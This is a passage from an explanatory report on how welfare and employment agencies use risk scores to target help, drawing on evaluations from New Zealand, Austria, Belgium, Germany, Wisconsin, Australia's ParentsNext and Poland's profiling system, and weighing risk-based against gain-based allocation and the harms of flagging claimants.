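The Ministry of Social Development regularly receives lists of school leavers and matches them with its own records. According to the ministry's *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025), its model uses their age, gender, exam results and school, and whether their families have received benefits. Until 2025 it also used records of contact with the child protection agency. The model estimates how much time each person will spend on benefits at 18 and 19, and the ministry turns this estimate into a rating from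 very low to very high. If the rating is high enough, the system sends it and the young person's contact details to a local organisation. The ministry's online guide, *How our Youth Service for NEET works*, says the organisation doesn't receive the other information behind the rating.

The 2020 version of the model had a 79% chance of rating a young person who later spent time on benefits as higher risk than one who didn't. But most participants don't come through the automatic system. Coaches find them through schools and the community, or young people come forward themselves. The organisation then asks the ministry for a rating, which determines whether they can join.

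*Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service* (Dixon and Crichton, 2016), written for the New Zealand Treasury, was the first thorough study of the programme. Participants hadn't been chosen at random, so Dixon and Crichton matched them with young people who had similar records but hadn't joined. They followed both groups for 18 to 24 months.

Participants were initially more likely than the comparison group to be in education, by up to 9 percentage points during the first year. They were also about 2 points more likely to complete a level 2 qualification, the school qualification the service aims for. But they were no more likely to find work, and they were more likely to go on benefits.

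The ministry's 2025 evaluation used the same method for people who joined between 2013 and 2022. The table shows how participants differed from their comparison groups two years after joining.

| Year of joining | Weeks in education, work or training | Weeks on a main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 3.0 fewer | 3.0 more |
| 2017–2020 | 3.2 fewer | 2.8 more |
| 2021–2022 | 4.0 fewer | 3.6 more |

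All of these differences are statistically significant. For the earliest group, the extra time on benefits grew to 11 weeks after six years. Participants who joined from 2017 onwards did gain slightly better qualifications in the first year, by about a tenth of a level on New Zealand's ten-level scale. The Ministry of Social Development's web page *How our Youth Service NEET works* is therefore right that the service has improved educational achievement, but it would give a fuller picture if it also mentioned time on benefits.

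Taken at face value, the results show that the service kept young people on benefits longer, when it was meant to keep them off. One possible reason is that coaches told them about benefits they were entitled to. But participants may also have already had worse prospects than the young people they were compared with. Suppose two girls have the same exam results and family history, and a teacher refers one of them to the service because she has stopped talking to her friends and is about to drop out. Matching treats the girls as equivalent, so if the referred girl later claims a benefit, the evaluation will count that as an effect of the service.

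The ministry's own figures show that a year before joining, about 90% of the 2013–2016 participants were in education, work or training, compared with 92% of the comparison group. A year after joining, the gap was 3 points, so most of it could have existed before the Youth Service did anything. Dixon and Crichton also found that the service's predecessor seemed to raise benefit receipt by about 2 points. Either both programmes backfired in a similar way, or matching makes youth programmes in New Zealand look worse than they are. The two evaluations of the Youth Service agree, but they share this weakness. The ministry says that settling the question would take a randomised trial.

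Simpler comparisons had made the Youth Service look much better. The Ministry of Social Development's *Evaluation report* (2014) covered a separate part of the service, for teenagers already on a youth benefit. It found that the share who moved on to an adult benefit had fallen by eight percentage points since the service began, but it compared young people in different years, when the job market and other policies also differed. Edwards and Judd, the officials who defended New Zealand's investment approach, also wrote that trials had shortened people's time on benefits, but James notes that their paper gave no detailed figures on costs and returns.

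In 2020 the ministry restricted the Youth Service to people with high or very high ratings and cut the average number of young people per coach from 43 to 20. The cost per participant rose from about 2,150 to 5,200 New Zealand dollars. The new participants were more disadvantaged, with 63% having no qualifications, up from 38%. Despite the much tighter targeting, the estimated effect on time on benefits didn't improve. Covid lockdowns may be partly responsible, since they kept coaches from meeting people face to face.

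The 2020 rule would also allow a better evaluation. Only people with at least a high rating can join, so an evaluator could compare those just above that threshold with those just below it. The comparison could be biased, though, because the organisation requesting a rating answers questions about the young person's attendance and other risks, and a coach who wants to help someone might give whatever answers would qualify them.

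Australia's Try, Test and Learn initiative had no such line, because it targeted whole groups, such as students on benefits. Comparing students with people outside the target groups would not show whether a project worked, since most students leave student payments when they finish their courses, with or without a mentor. To measure a project's effect, an evaluator would need similar students who had no access to it, ideally because they had lost a lottery for places.

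### Voluntary support in Austria

Whereas Kentucky combined a service with an obligation, Austria tried replacing obligations with voluntary support for people whose prospects were already very poor. Böheim, Eppel and Mahringer (2024), in *Impact Evaluation of a New Counselling and Support Programme for Unemployed*, studied pilots that the country's employment service launched in late 2017 and 2018. The service designed the programme for people its planned scoring model would place in the lowest group, but eligibility for the pilots depended on fixed rules. Participants had to have been unemployed for at least two years and meet two of three conditions: having no education beyond compulsory schooling, being at least 45, or having a health problem.

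They had to attend one information session and could then choose whether to join. Those who joined could use an open meeting space, a repair café, exercise groups, workshops and individual counselling, all meant to help them cope with daily life and regain confidence. They no longer had to attend the usual meetings and courses, and they received job suggestions only if they asked. The employment service hoped this would lead to at least as much work as before, for less money.

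Böheim and colleagues compared 60 local offices that introduced the programme in early 2018 with 18 that hadn't done so by the end of the year. The offices weren't chosen at random, so a direct comparison could reflect differences in local job markets. They therefore compared how much outcomes had changed at each set of offices since earlier years. If the average time unemployed rose by 10 days at the pilot offices and fell by 2 days at the others, the estimated effect would be an increase of 12 days. This method is valid if outcomes at both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

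They also counted everyone eligible, including those who didn't join, because people who join a voluntary programme may be more motivated than those who don't. This gave them 13,279 people at the pilot offices and 14,214 at the others.

Over the following year, people at the pilot offices spent 12.4 more days unemployed than expected (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.2). They also spent 7.4 fewer days in work, though this difference could be due to chance. The employment service spent 403 euros more per eligible person, including benefits, programmes and counselling.

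Only 22% of eligible people joined. If the programme had no effect on those who didn't join, each participant would have spent about 56 more days unemployed. But it may have affected non-participants too, since caseworkers had fewer people to see and may have thought less of those who turned the offer down. Offices where more people joined had worse results, so low take-up doesn't explain the programme's lack of success.

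The pilot's voluntary support partly replaced jobs that the employment service paid public and non-profit organisations to create, so the figures don't show that voluntary support is useless. People at the pilot offices spent 9.1 fewer days in these jobs, which is more than the whole fall in days worked. A pilot that had added the support and kept these jobs might have had different results. Böheim and colleagues also followed people for only one year and couldn't measure confidence or well-being, the programme's immediate aims. Interviews in a separate study suggested that participants were very satisfied, partly because nobody had forced them to come.

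The pilots also provide little evidence about early help, because the eligible people at the pilot offices had already been unemployed for almost four years on average.

### Separating the flag, the service and the obligation

None of these programmes alone can show how much a flag, a service and an obligation each contribute. Kentucky used one letter to tell people it had picked them out, offer them help and threaten their benefits. The timing of departures shows that the letter had an effect before the services did, but not whether people reacted to the threat or to learning that the state expected them to struggle. Black and colleagues discuss a similar result from Restart, a British programme that required people to attend an interview after six months on benefits. Many left benefits when they heard about the interview.

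An agency could separate the effects by dividing claimants with similar scores into four groups at random. The numbers here are invented.

| What the agency does | Average weeks on benefits |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody sees the score | 20 |
| Shows the caseworker a flag | 20 |
| Shows the flag and offers an optional course | 19 |
| Shows the flag and makes the same course compulsory | 17 |

In this example, the flag has no effect, offering a course shortens time on benefits by one week, and making the course compulsory shortens it by another two. Those two weeks could come from people who learned something on a course they would otherwise have skipped, or from people who left benefits to avoid it. The dates when people left would help distinguish these explanations, as they did in Kentucky.

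A large agency could run such a trial. If time on benefits varied as much as it did in Kentucky, 1,000 people in each group would be enough to measure each difference to within about a week. Detecting an effect as small as Florida's 0.41 weeks would require a larger trial.

An agency that uses more than one threshold can also separate some of the effects of a warning. Suppose it offers a course to everyone with a score above 50% and makes the course compulsory above 70%. A jump in outcomes at 50% would show the combined effect of the flag and the offer, while a jump at 70% would show the effect of compulsion. With a single threshold, all three would start at the same score, so the agency couldn't separate their effects.

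## Should scarce help go to those at highest risk?

Help shortened time on benefits for some people in Kentucky, but an agency with more claimants than places has to choose who gets it. Kentucky filled its places in order of risk score, starting with the highest. That rule prevents the most long stays on benefits only if help makes the biggest difference to the people at highest risk.

Suppose an agency has 100 places on a course and two groups of 100 claimants. The course would cut the share who become long-term recipients from 80% to 78% in group A, and from 50% to 38% in group B. This reduction, which economists call the treatment effect, is 2 percentage points in group A and 12 in group B.

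| Who gets the 100 places | Long-term recipients in A | Long-term recipients in B | Long stays prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Group A (highest risk) | 78 | 50 | 2 |
| Group B (highest gain) | 80 | 38 | 12 |

The usual measures of a model's quality would not reveal this difference. If the agency fills the course from group A, 80% of the people on it would have had a long stay without it, compared with 50% if the agency fills it from group B. Choosing A gives higher precision but prevents only a sixth as many long stays.

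Körtner and Bonoli, in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, distinguish profiling people by risk from "targeting", which means choosing a programme that would benefit someone. An agency can estimate risk from past records alone, but to estimate how much a programme would help, it has to compare people who got help with similar people who didn't. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results doesn't improve them unless somebody then acts, for instance by providing a tutor.

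Ranking by gain differs from cream-skimming, although both may pass over the people with the worst prospects. Suppose 10% of a third group, C, will become long-term recipients without the course and 9% with it. A provider paid a fee for every client who leaves benefits would fill the course from group C, since 91% of them leave. An agency ranking by gain would put group C last, because the course lowers their risk by only one percentage point.

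### Job-search counselling in Flanders

Real services can work like the course in this example. According to a notice from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics, counselling speeds up the return to work overall but does little for the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for a long time. The notice, *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), describes the findings of *At risk or responsive*, an October 2026 column by the economists Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn.

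Mueller described the project, which covers Belgium, in a lecture in Zurich. According to Wyler-Zerboni (2025), in *Out of work, out of luck?*, it uses administrative records and a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers determined who got help among similar people. Simply comparing jobseekers with and without counselling would have been misleading, because Flemish counsellors pick some of the participants themselves, apparently using knowledge that the risk score misses, as Ernst and colleagues found. If they pick people who are about to find work anyway, counselling will look more effective than it is.

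The people who responded most to counselling were those already more likely to find work. Part of the reason could be that the same proportional increase adds more to a higher starting chance. If counselling raises everyone's chance of finding a job by a fifth, someone with a 50% chance goes up to 60%, while someone with a 10% chance goes up to only 12%. Counselling also can't do much about some obstacles. A jobseeker with a serious back injury may send out twice as many applications and still find no employer who can take her on.

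At the other extreme, help can't reduce a 5% risk of long-term unemployment by more than 5 percentage points. So the largest gains may well be somewhere in the middle, and a risk score could still help an agency avoid spending money on people who are almost certain to leave benefits without help.

In the earlier Flemish experiment, which invited jobseekers to an information session, those with little education gained the most. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but jobseekers with little education are a much broader group than people with the highest risk scores, and an invitation is a different kind of help from counselling.

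Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn conclude that combining predictions of risk and responsiveness can make scarce support "substantially more effective". One way to combine them is to consider only people with a risk above 60%, and then pick those with the highest gain. Suppose there is also a group D, with a 70% risk that the course lowers to 60%. An agency using this rule would give its places to group D and prevent 10 long stays. That is two fewer than if it ranked by gain alone, but the places would go to people with much worse prospects than group B.

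### Who gains from training

Unlike a short meeting, a training course leaves people less time to look for work, which economists call the lock-in effect. If someone with a 30% chance of finding a job each month stops looking altogether during a four-month course, she gives up a 76% chance of finding one in that time, compared with 19% for someone whose monthly chance is 5%. People with poor prospects may therefore gain more from training, because they give up a smaller chance of finding work during the course.

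Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2020), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, found this pattern in Flanders. They studied about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. They compared people who started one of three kinds of training in their first nine months of unemployment with similar people who had not started any programme by then. They followed both groups for 30 months.

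| Training | Average length | Effect on time in work over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Short vocational course | 3.8 months | 3.4 months more |
| Longer vocational course | 7.2 months | 1 month more |
| Orientation, to help people choose an occupation | 1 month | 1.4 months less |

All three kinds of training eventually improved people's chances of work, but the orientation course had such a large and lasting lock-in effect that it reduced total time in work. Recent migrants who spoke little Dutch gained more than others.

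Cockx and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the employment service gave the same number of places on each course to different people. They used a causal forest, a relative of the random forest that divides people by how much a programme seems to help them rather than by how likely they are to find work. Reassigning people to the programmes with the highest estimated gains would have raised time in work by nearly 20% and cut time unemployed by 8%. In the published version, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2023) put each change at more than one month out of 30.

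A simpler rule, a decision tree with at most four yes-or-no questions per person, achieved about 80% of the gain. With three questions, the gain in employment was similar, but the fall in unemployment was only half as large. The three-question rule relied mainly on age, country of birth and knowledge of Dutch, so caseworkers and anyone who objected to it could easily understand it.

An early version of the study, *Priority to Unemployed Immigrants*, also tested a rule close to ranking by risk. Giving priority to people with low employability, mostly recent migrants, achieved about half the gains of the more sophisticated rules. So a risk score would probably have been a reasonable but imperfect guide to who should get training in Flanders. For counselling, it would have selected many of the people who gained least.

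These results are simulated, and people were not assigned to courses at random. Cockx and colleagues had unusually detailed records, going back to 1991, and checked their method with a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" where there shouldn't be one. They left intensive counselling out of the study because it did badly on that test.

### Why gain is harder to predict

If gain is what matters, an agency might want to replace its risk scores with predictions of gain, but this takes far more data. Records of 1,000 past claimants from group B would be enough to estimate the group's 50% risk to within about 3 percentage points. Suppose the group's true gain from the course is 12 points. A trial with 100 people from the group on the course and 100 not on it could easily give any figure from −2 to 26. Even with 1,000 people on each side, the likely range is about 8 to 16.

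Choosing the group with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose the course has a true gain of 5 points in each of ten groups, and the agency runs a trial in every group that compares 100 people who take the course with 100 who don't. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 16 points. If the agency then sends everyone from that group on the course, the expected gain is still only 5 points.

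A rougher guide, such as a risk score, can therefore work better. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) describes a study by Athey and colleagues of efforts to nudge students to renew their financial aid. Targeting students by their predicted behaviour could work better than targeting them by the estimated effect of the nudge. This favours risk scores where effects are small and people at higher risk usually gain more. It doesn't support using them where the people at highest risk gain very little, as with counselling in Flanders.

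Risk scores also have a flaw that affects either approach. Ideally, the agency would know each person's risk without help, but its records come from years when caseworkers were already helping some people. Suppose a group would have a 60% risk without help, and caseworkers have always sent its members on a course that lowers that risk to 40%. A model fitted to these records will predict 40%. If the agency then gives its places to people with a score of 50%, this group will lose the course and its risk will return to 60%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a similar choice in medicine, where doctors could rank transplant patients partly by how long they would survive without a transplant.

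Sansone and Zhu predict who is at risk, not who would gain most from help, and they describe this as a first step. Caseworkers could then use their expertise and the results of past trials to assign people to programmes that work. Sansone and Zhu also suggest "contextual bandit" algorithms, which try different programmes on similar people and gradually send more of them to whichever works best. This would be quick if the outcome were attendance at a job interview, but the first full result would take four years if the outcome were the share of that time spent on benefits.

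### When caseworkers ignore the advice

An agency with good predictions of who will gain from help still needs its staff to use them. Lechner, one of the economists behind the Flemish training study, had tested this in a Swiss trial with Stefanie Behncke and Markus Frölich, reported in their 2009 paper *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. The trial used software that predicted how each unemployed person would do after each available programme and recommended the best one. In the pilot offices, a lottery gave half the caseworkers access to the software. Those caseworkers could still choose any programme, and they largely ignored the recommendations.

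The trial therefore couldn't show whether the recommendations would help if followed. Suppose each recommendation would add 10 days of work if a caseworker followed it, but caseworkers follow only one in ten. The average effect would then be one day, which is too small for most trials to detect.

The caseworkers may have distrusted software whose results they couldn't question, or known things about their clients that it didn't take into account. They may also have had different aims. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that building social preferences into a prediction can backfire, because decision-makers who don't share those preferences may disregard the prediction altogether. A caseworker who believes the neediest should come first probably won't follow a ranking by gain. Showing her separate estimates of risk and gain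 would at least let her see the trade-off.

### The claim of the worst-off

There is a moral argument for giving scarce help to those at highest risk. Sansone and Zhu write that policymakers may put the most vulnerable people first even if that doesn't produce the largest gains from a programme. A public service owes something to people with very poor prospects, and if it always helps those who respond best, some people may never get help.

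In the example, giving the places to group A prevents 2 long stays instead of 12. To justify this, the agency would have to count one long stay prevented in group A as worth more than six in group B. It might do so because people in group A may have longer stays ahead of them, so that preventing each one spares them more years of poverty. They may also be poorer or in worse health to begin with. The course could also help them in ways that don't show up in benefit records, as the Austrian support programme may have done for participants who liked it but didn't find work.

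However, a risk score measures people's prospects in advance, not how badly off they end up. Without help, 50 people in group B will spend years on benefits, and their lives during those years may be just as hard as those of the 80 in group A. With help, 12 of those 50 could avoid this. Someone who thinks fairness depends on people's chances at the start will favour group A, but someone who thinks it depends on how people's lives turn out has much less reason to, unless long stays on benefits are worse in group A.

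Belgium's unemployment benefits had no time limit when Cockx and colleagues did their study, but the federal government introduced a two-year cap in 2025. Almost 44,000 Flemish jobseekers were at risk of losing their benefits in the first half of 2026, according to Belga's *Nearly 44,000 Flemish job seekers risk losing benefits* (2026). The cap makes it more valuable to prevent long-term unemployment among those at highest risk, but it doesn't make counselling more effective for them.

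### A different service

The people in group A may need something other than this course. STICERD's notice on the Flemish study says the results highlight "the need for different support for those hardest to help". Sansone and Zhu also argue that people at high risk because of a disability or because they care for someone would probably need different programmes from people at high risk because of their age or migration status.

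People who gain little from one service may still benefit from another, but a better service for group A may also cost more. Suppose intensive support lowers their risk by 15 percentage points but costs five times as much per person as the course. The money for 100 course places would then fund 20 intensive places and prevent 3 long stays, compared with 2 if the course went to group A and 12 if it went to group B. If intensive support cost only twice as much as the course, the same money would fund 50 places and prevent 7 or 8 long stays. Choosing group A would then require giving much less extra weight to helping the worst-off.

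Someone also has to check that the different service works. Austria designed one for people with very poor prospects, and those offered it spent slightly longer unemployed than expected. An agency can use a risk score to estimate how many people might need such a service, but not to decide what the service should be.

### More places or better prediction?

An agency with money to spare could pay for more places or try to improve its model. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared these options for German jobseekers, more places usually won. They based the comparison on what they call the prediction-access ratio:

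ratio = (extra at-risk people found by adding places) ÷ (extra at-risk people found by improving prediction)

A ratio of 3 means that a given increase in places finds three times as many extra people as an equal increase in R².

To see when the ratio is high, they first worked it out for an idealised population. They assumed that outcomes follow a bell curve, and that the prediction errors do too and are unrelated to the predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is then the square root of R². If the agency wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can see a share α, the share of at-risk people it finds is

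V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) ÷ β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the worst share α, and Φ₂ is the share of people beyond both cut-offs, who are predicted to do badly and actually do. Dividing Φ₂ by β gives recall.

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 jobseekers are at risk, the agency can see 100 people, and its model has an R² of 0.15. The formula gives these results:

| | People seen | R² | At-risk people found |
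|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0.15 | 35 |
| More places | 200 | 0.15 | 60 |
| Better prediction | 100 | 0.25 | 43 |

Adding 100 places finds 25 more people, about three times the 8 found by raising R² by 0.1. At the starting point, the count in the real German records was 42 rather than 35, because the records don't fit the assumptions exactly.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that, for small changes in this idealised population, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are at risk, and the agency has places for no more people than are at risk. When places are very scarce, the ratio becomes very large. Nearly everyone the agency sees is then at risk, so a better ranking can hardly improve the list, while almost every extra place goes to another person at risk.

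Better prediction helps most when predictions are very poor or almost perfect, which is why it has been called "a first and last-mile effort". When predictions are poor, a small rise in R² produces a large rise in the correlation between predictions and outcomes, because the correlation is the square root of R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.10, but raising R² from 0.15 to 0.16 raises it only from 0.39 to 0.40. An agency that currently chooses people at random therefore gains a lot from even a crude model. Better prediction also helps a lot when predictions are almost perfect and the agency has exactly enough places for everyone at risk, because each remaining mistake wastes a place that someone needed.

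The German data broadly matched the theory. To see three quarters of the people at risk, an agency needed enough capacity for the share of jobseekers who were at risk, plus about another 25% of all jobseekers. This extra capacity stayed much the same whether the agency defined the at-risk group narrowly or broadly.

Cost can reverse the decision. The agency should add places if their cost, divided by the cost of the better model, is less than the ratio. Suppose the 100 extra places in the table cost $60,000, or $2,400 for each extra person found. If the better model costs $30,000, or $3,750 for each extra person found, adding places is cheaper per person. If the model costs $10,000, or $1,250 per person, improving the model is cheaper.

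That assumes someone can supply the better model. In Sweden, adding the rest of the register data to basic facts and employment history raised R² by less than 0.01, so an agency may not be able to raise it by 0.1 however much it spends. But the four-question tree that did almost as well as the complex model in Germany fits on a single sheet of paper, and caseworkers can understand it.

The ratio also measures how many at-risk people an agency finds, not how many it helps. Suppose group A had 200 people instead of 100. Doubling the places and filling them by risk would prevent 4 long stays, while keeping 100 places and filling them from group B would prevent 12. For this agency, a trial to find out who gains from the course would be more useful than extra places or a more accurate risk score.

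### Helping a whole area, or everyone

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which gave students a risk score, to reduce racial gaps in achievement and help more students graduate. The state's education department maintains that the system's predictions can lead to interventions that keep students from dropping out. But the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

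Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied nearly a decade of the system's records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The scores ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the evidence was also consistent with no effect. They also argued that the state could have directed help just as efficiently using only information about students' schools and districts, because dropout was so concentrated in disadvantaged ones.

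Whether this would work for benefits depends on how unevenly long-term recipients are spread across areas. Suppose two towns each have 500 new claimants, and 150 of the 1,000 will become long-term recipients. If 120 of those live in one town, an agency that helps every claimant there reaches 80% of them without scoring anyone. If 80 live in one town and 70 in the other, helping everyone in the first town reaches only 53%, hardly better than choosing 500 claimants at random.

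The Australian data look more like the second case. Sansone and Zhu's regression predicted no better with postcodes than without them. They didn't test how well postcodes would work alone, but for Australian benefits, an individual's record clearly contains much that an area average would miss.

An agency could also offer help to everyone, which makes sense when it is cheap. Suppose the agency values preventing a long stay at $10,000. A course that costs $1,000 is worth providing to anyone whose risk it lowers by at least 10 points, which includes group B but not group A. If the course costs $50, it is worth providing to anyone whose risk it lowers by at least half a point, so the agency can help both groups without ranking them.

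The Flemish invitation cost 26 euros per person, little enough that inviting everyone would have saved more than it cost. It saved about 179 euros in benefits for each jobseeker with little education. These jobseekers made up 31% of the people in the experiment, so inviting everyone would have saved about 55 euros per person even if nobody else gained anything. If half of the extra work came at the expense of other jobseekers, the saving would fall to about 28 euros, still just above the cost.

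## What does being flagged do to a person?

The 26 euros Flanders spent on each early invitation doesn't include any harm to the person invited. A flag can harm Denise even if she would soon have left benefits anyway. Her caseworker may expect less of her and put less effort into her case, and the agency may offer her less help. The agency may also make her attend meetings and report on what she does, and sanction her if she fails to do either. She may feel judged, and delay claiming benefits the next time she needs them.

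Agencies record whose payments they suspend and which services people can use, so there are figures for some of these harms. There is much less evidence on caseworkers' lowered expectations and claimants' shame, which nobody records.

### ParentsNext: chosen by risk, required to attend

Under Australia's ParentsNext program, being flagged came with obligations. The program was for people on Parenting Payment, a benefit for low-income parents of young children, and was meant to prepare them for work by the time their youngest child started school. One of its aims, according to the Department of Social Services' *ParentsNext*, was to give early help to parents "at risk of long-term welfare dependency". It began as a trial in ten areas in 2016 and went national in July 2018. About 95% of participants were women, and three quarters were single parents.

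*ParentsNext 2018-2021 Evaluation Report* (Henderson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2022), the government's own evaluation, sets out the first national selection rules. A parent had to take part if she had a child under six, had been on Parenting Payment for at least six months and had reported no earnings in that time. She also had to have left school early, have a youngest child aged at least five, or have a high score on the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a questionnaire that estimates a person's risk of long-term unemployment. For parents in the last group, a risk score led directly to the obligation to take part. In some areas the rules applied to mothers of six-month-old babies.

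In July 2021 the government stopped using the score to select parents. The new rules applied to parents under 55 whose youngest child was between nine months and six years old and who had reported no paid work for six months, according to the House Select Committee on Workforce Australia Employment Services' *Your Future Planning* (2023). How soon they had to join depended on their age and schooling.

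| Parent | Continuous time on benefits before she had to join |
|---|---|
| Under 22, had not finished school | 6 months |
| 22 or over, had not finished school | 2 years |
| 22 or over, had finished school | 4 years |

These rules mostly flagged people after a long stay on benefits instead of predicting one, and some of those flagged needed little help. *Program design*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia committee's report, cites an Australian Council of Social Service estimate that 40% of participants in 2021 would not benefit because they already had a vocational or university education. That estimate is probably too high, since a graduate who has been out of work for years may still want help. But the chapter also describes a participant with a PhD who struggled to convince the organisation handling her case that story time might not be the best use of her time.

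The government paid outside organisations, called providers, to run the programme. A participant usually met her provider every three months. She had to agree to a plan with at least one activity, such as a course or a playgroup, and might have to report her attendance every fortnight. If she missed a requirement and didn't give a good reason or get back in touch within two business days, a computer system suspended her payment. Before December 2020 she didn't have those two days. Contacting the provider restarted the payment. After 28 days without contact, the agency cancelled it, and she had to wait at least four weeks to reapply.

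### How much did the suspensions hurt?

From July 2018 to December 2020, the system suspended the payments of 50,171 parents, nearly three times each on average. Henderson and colleagues report that suspensions averaged 3.5 business days and that 1,057 payments were cancelled. In 2021–22, the system suspended the payments of 25,920 participants, or 22%, according to the Parliament of Australia's chapter *Compliance and enforcement*. More than four in five of that year's suspensions were for missing an appointment.

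A suspension delays a payment only if it lasts until payday, and official figures disagree about how often that happened. Henderson and colleagues, using data from the end of 2018, report that 15% of suspensions delayed a payment, by three days on average. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2023) gives a range of 1.6% to 2.6% for 2018–19 to 2021–22. Applied to all 141,289 suspensions up to December 2020, the higher figure would mean about 21,000 late payments, and the lower range between 2,300 and 3,700. Both sources cover late 2018, so they probably counted delays differently. Lasting losses were rare. Of more than 220,000 parents who had taken part since 2018, only 17 incurred a financial penalty.

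These figures don't measure how worried parents were. A parent who received a suspension notice on a Friday often couldn't reach her provider until Monday, and didn't know whether she would be able to pay the rent. One mother told the committee that she sometimes stayed up past midnight to file her report on time. Another told the evaluators that her children had no school food one Friday and that the family had practically starved over the weekend. These accounts show how the harm happens, but not how common it was. In the evaluation's survey, about two thirds of participants thought the programme had improved their chances of reaching their education or work goals.

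The rules also affected the help parents received. Providers had to both support parents and report their failures, and Parliament of Australia describes staff who recorded absent parents as present to spare them a suspension, then sorted things out later. Other providers found the threat of suspension useful. CatholicCare Wollongong recorded missed appointments so that parents it couldn't reach, usually because they were homeless or facing domestic violence, would have to call to restart their payments. Staff could then check that they were safe. This worked as a way of making contact, but it stopped the income of parents who might have just fled their homes.

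It is hard to say whether ParentsNext achieved enough to justify this. Henderson and colleagues estimate that in 2018 it raised the share of early school leavers starting some form of education by 6 to 12 percentage points, and that in 2019–20 it raised employment among parents whose youngest child was five by 15 to 18 points. But the employment estimate comes from comparing these parents with parents of four-year-olds. Many of the five-year-olds would have started school during the eight-month follow-up, giving their mothers more time to work with or without ParentsNext. Neither estimate can separate the effect of the help from that of compulsion, because participants got both.

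### How ParentsNext ended

In 2019 a Senate committee said the programme should not continue in its current form. In 2021 parliament's human rights committee recommended making it voluntary. In February 2023 the House Select Committee on Workforce Australia Employment Services recommended abolishing it, writing that it "does too much harm for the good it also does".

The House committee wanted a new service that would be voluntary until a parent's youngest child turned three. After that, parents would have to attend occasional appointments but not report on activities. The agency could withhold part of a payment, perhaps 25% to 30%, but never all of it.

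The government made ParentsNext voluntary from 5 May 2023, with no suspensions or penalties. In November 2024 it replaced the programme with Parent Pathways, which is also voluntary.

### Poland: a low score closed the door

In Poland a bad score mostly meant losing access to help. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The ministry kept the method secret until a court ordered its release. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska then analysed its questions and scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

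The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 answers from the office's records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". People with up to 22 points went into the first profile, those with 23 to 59 into the second, and those with 60 or more into the third. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire and a statistician revised it slightly, so it was a points system like Catalonia's rather than a model fitted to past outcomes.

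The table shows how Halina, an invented claimant, could score 60 if she got no points on the other questions.

| Halina's record or answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for two years or more | 6 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | 5 |
| Is a woman | 1 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Would not register if she had other insurance | 4 |
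| Sees no chance of finding work, and thinks the office should find it for her | 7 |
| Cannot say when she could start | 8 |
| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | 4 |
| Would rather stay out of work than take the minimum wage | 7 |
| Wants to work to provide for her family | 1 |
| **Total** | **60** |

Halina's first five answers, which concern things she can do little about, were already enough to put her in the second profile. Her other answers moved her into the third by a single point. A man with the same answers would have stayed in the second.

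A person's profile largely determined what help they could get. People in the first profile could mainly use the job-matching service, though an office could offer them more if it saw good reason. Those in the second could apply for training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business. Those in the third could use none of the regular services. Offices could legally send them to outside contractors or to two kinds of optional programme, but few offices had either. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the third profile contained 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

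The third profile did have one advantage, because people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work or risk a sanction. Registering as unemployed in Poland brings this insurance, and fewer than 17% of those registered also received unemployment benefit. The arrangement suited people who had registered only for the insurance, but not those who wanted a training course.

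### Why counsellors rarely changed the result

Polish counsellors overrode the computer in only 0.58% of cases, compared with 20% in Catalonia. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, suggest one reason for the low Polish figure. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. Each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and most interviews in 2015 lasted no more than four minutes.

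Despite the low figure, counsellors still decided how to explain each question and which of the set answers came closest to what the person had said. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record weren't among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was having no address. A choice like that could change someone's profile without being recorded as an override.

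The people being profiled could do even less, as they had no way to appeal. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from them in case they gave false answers to get more help. One man told the researchers that he didn't know which profile he was in, or even what the profiles were. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that shutting people out of programmes in this way was discriminatory, which was one of several reasons the government withdrew the system in 2019.

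### Lower expectations

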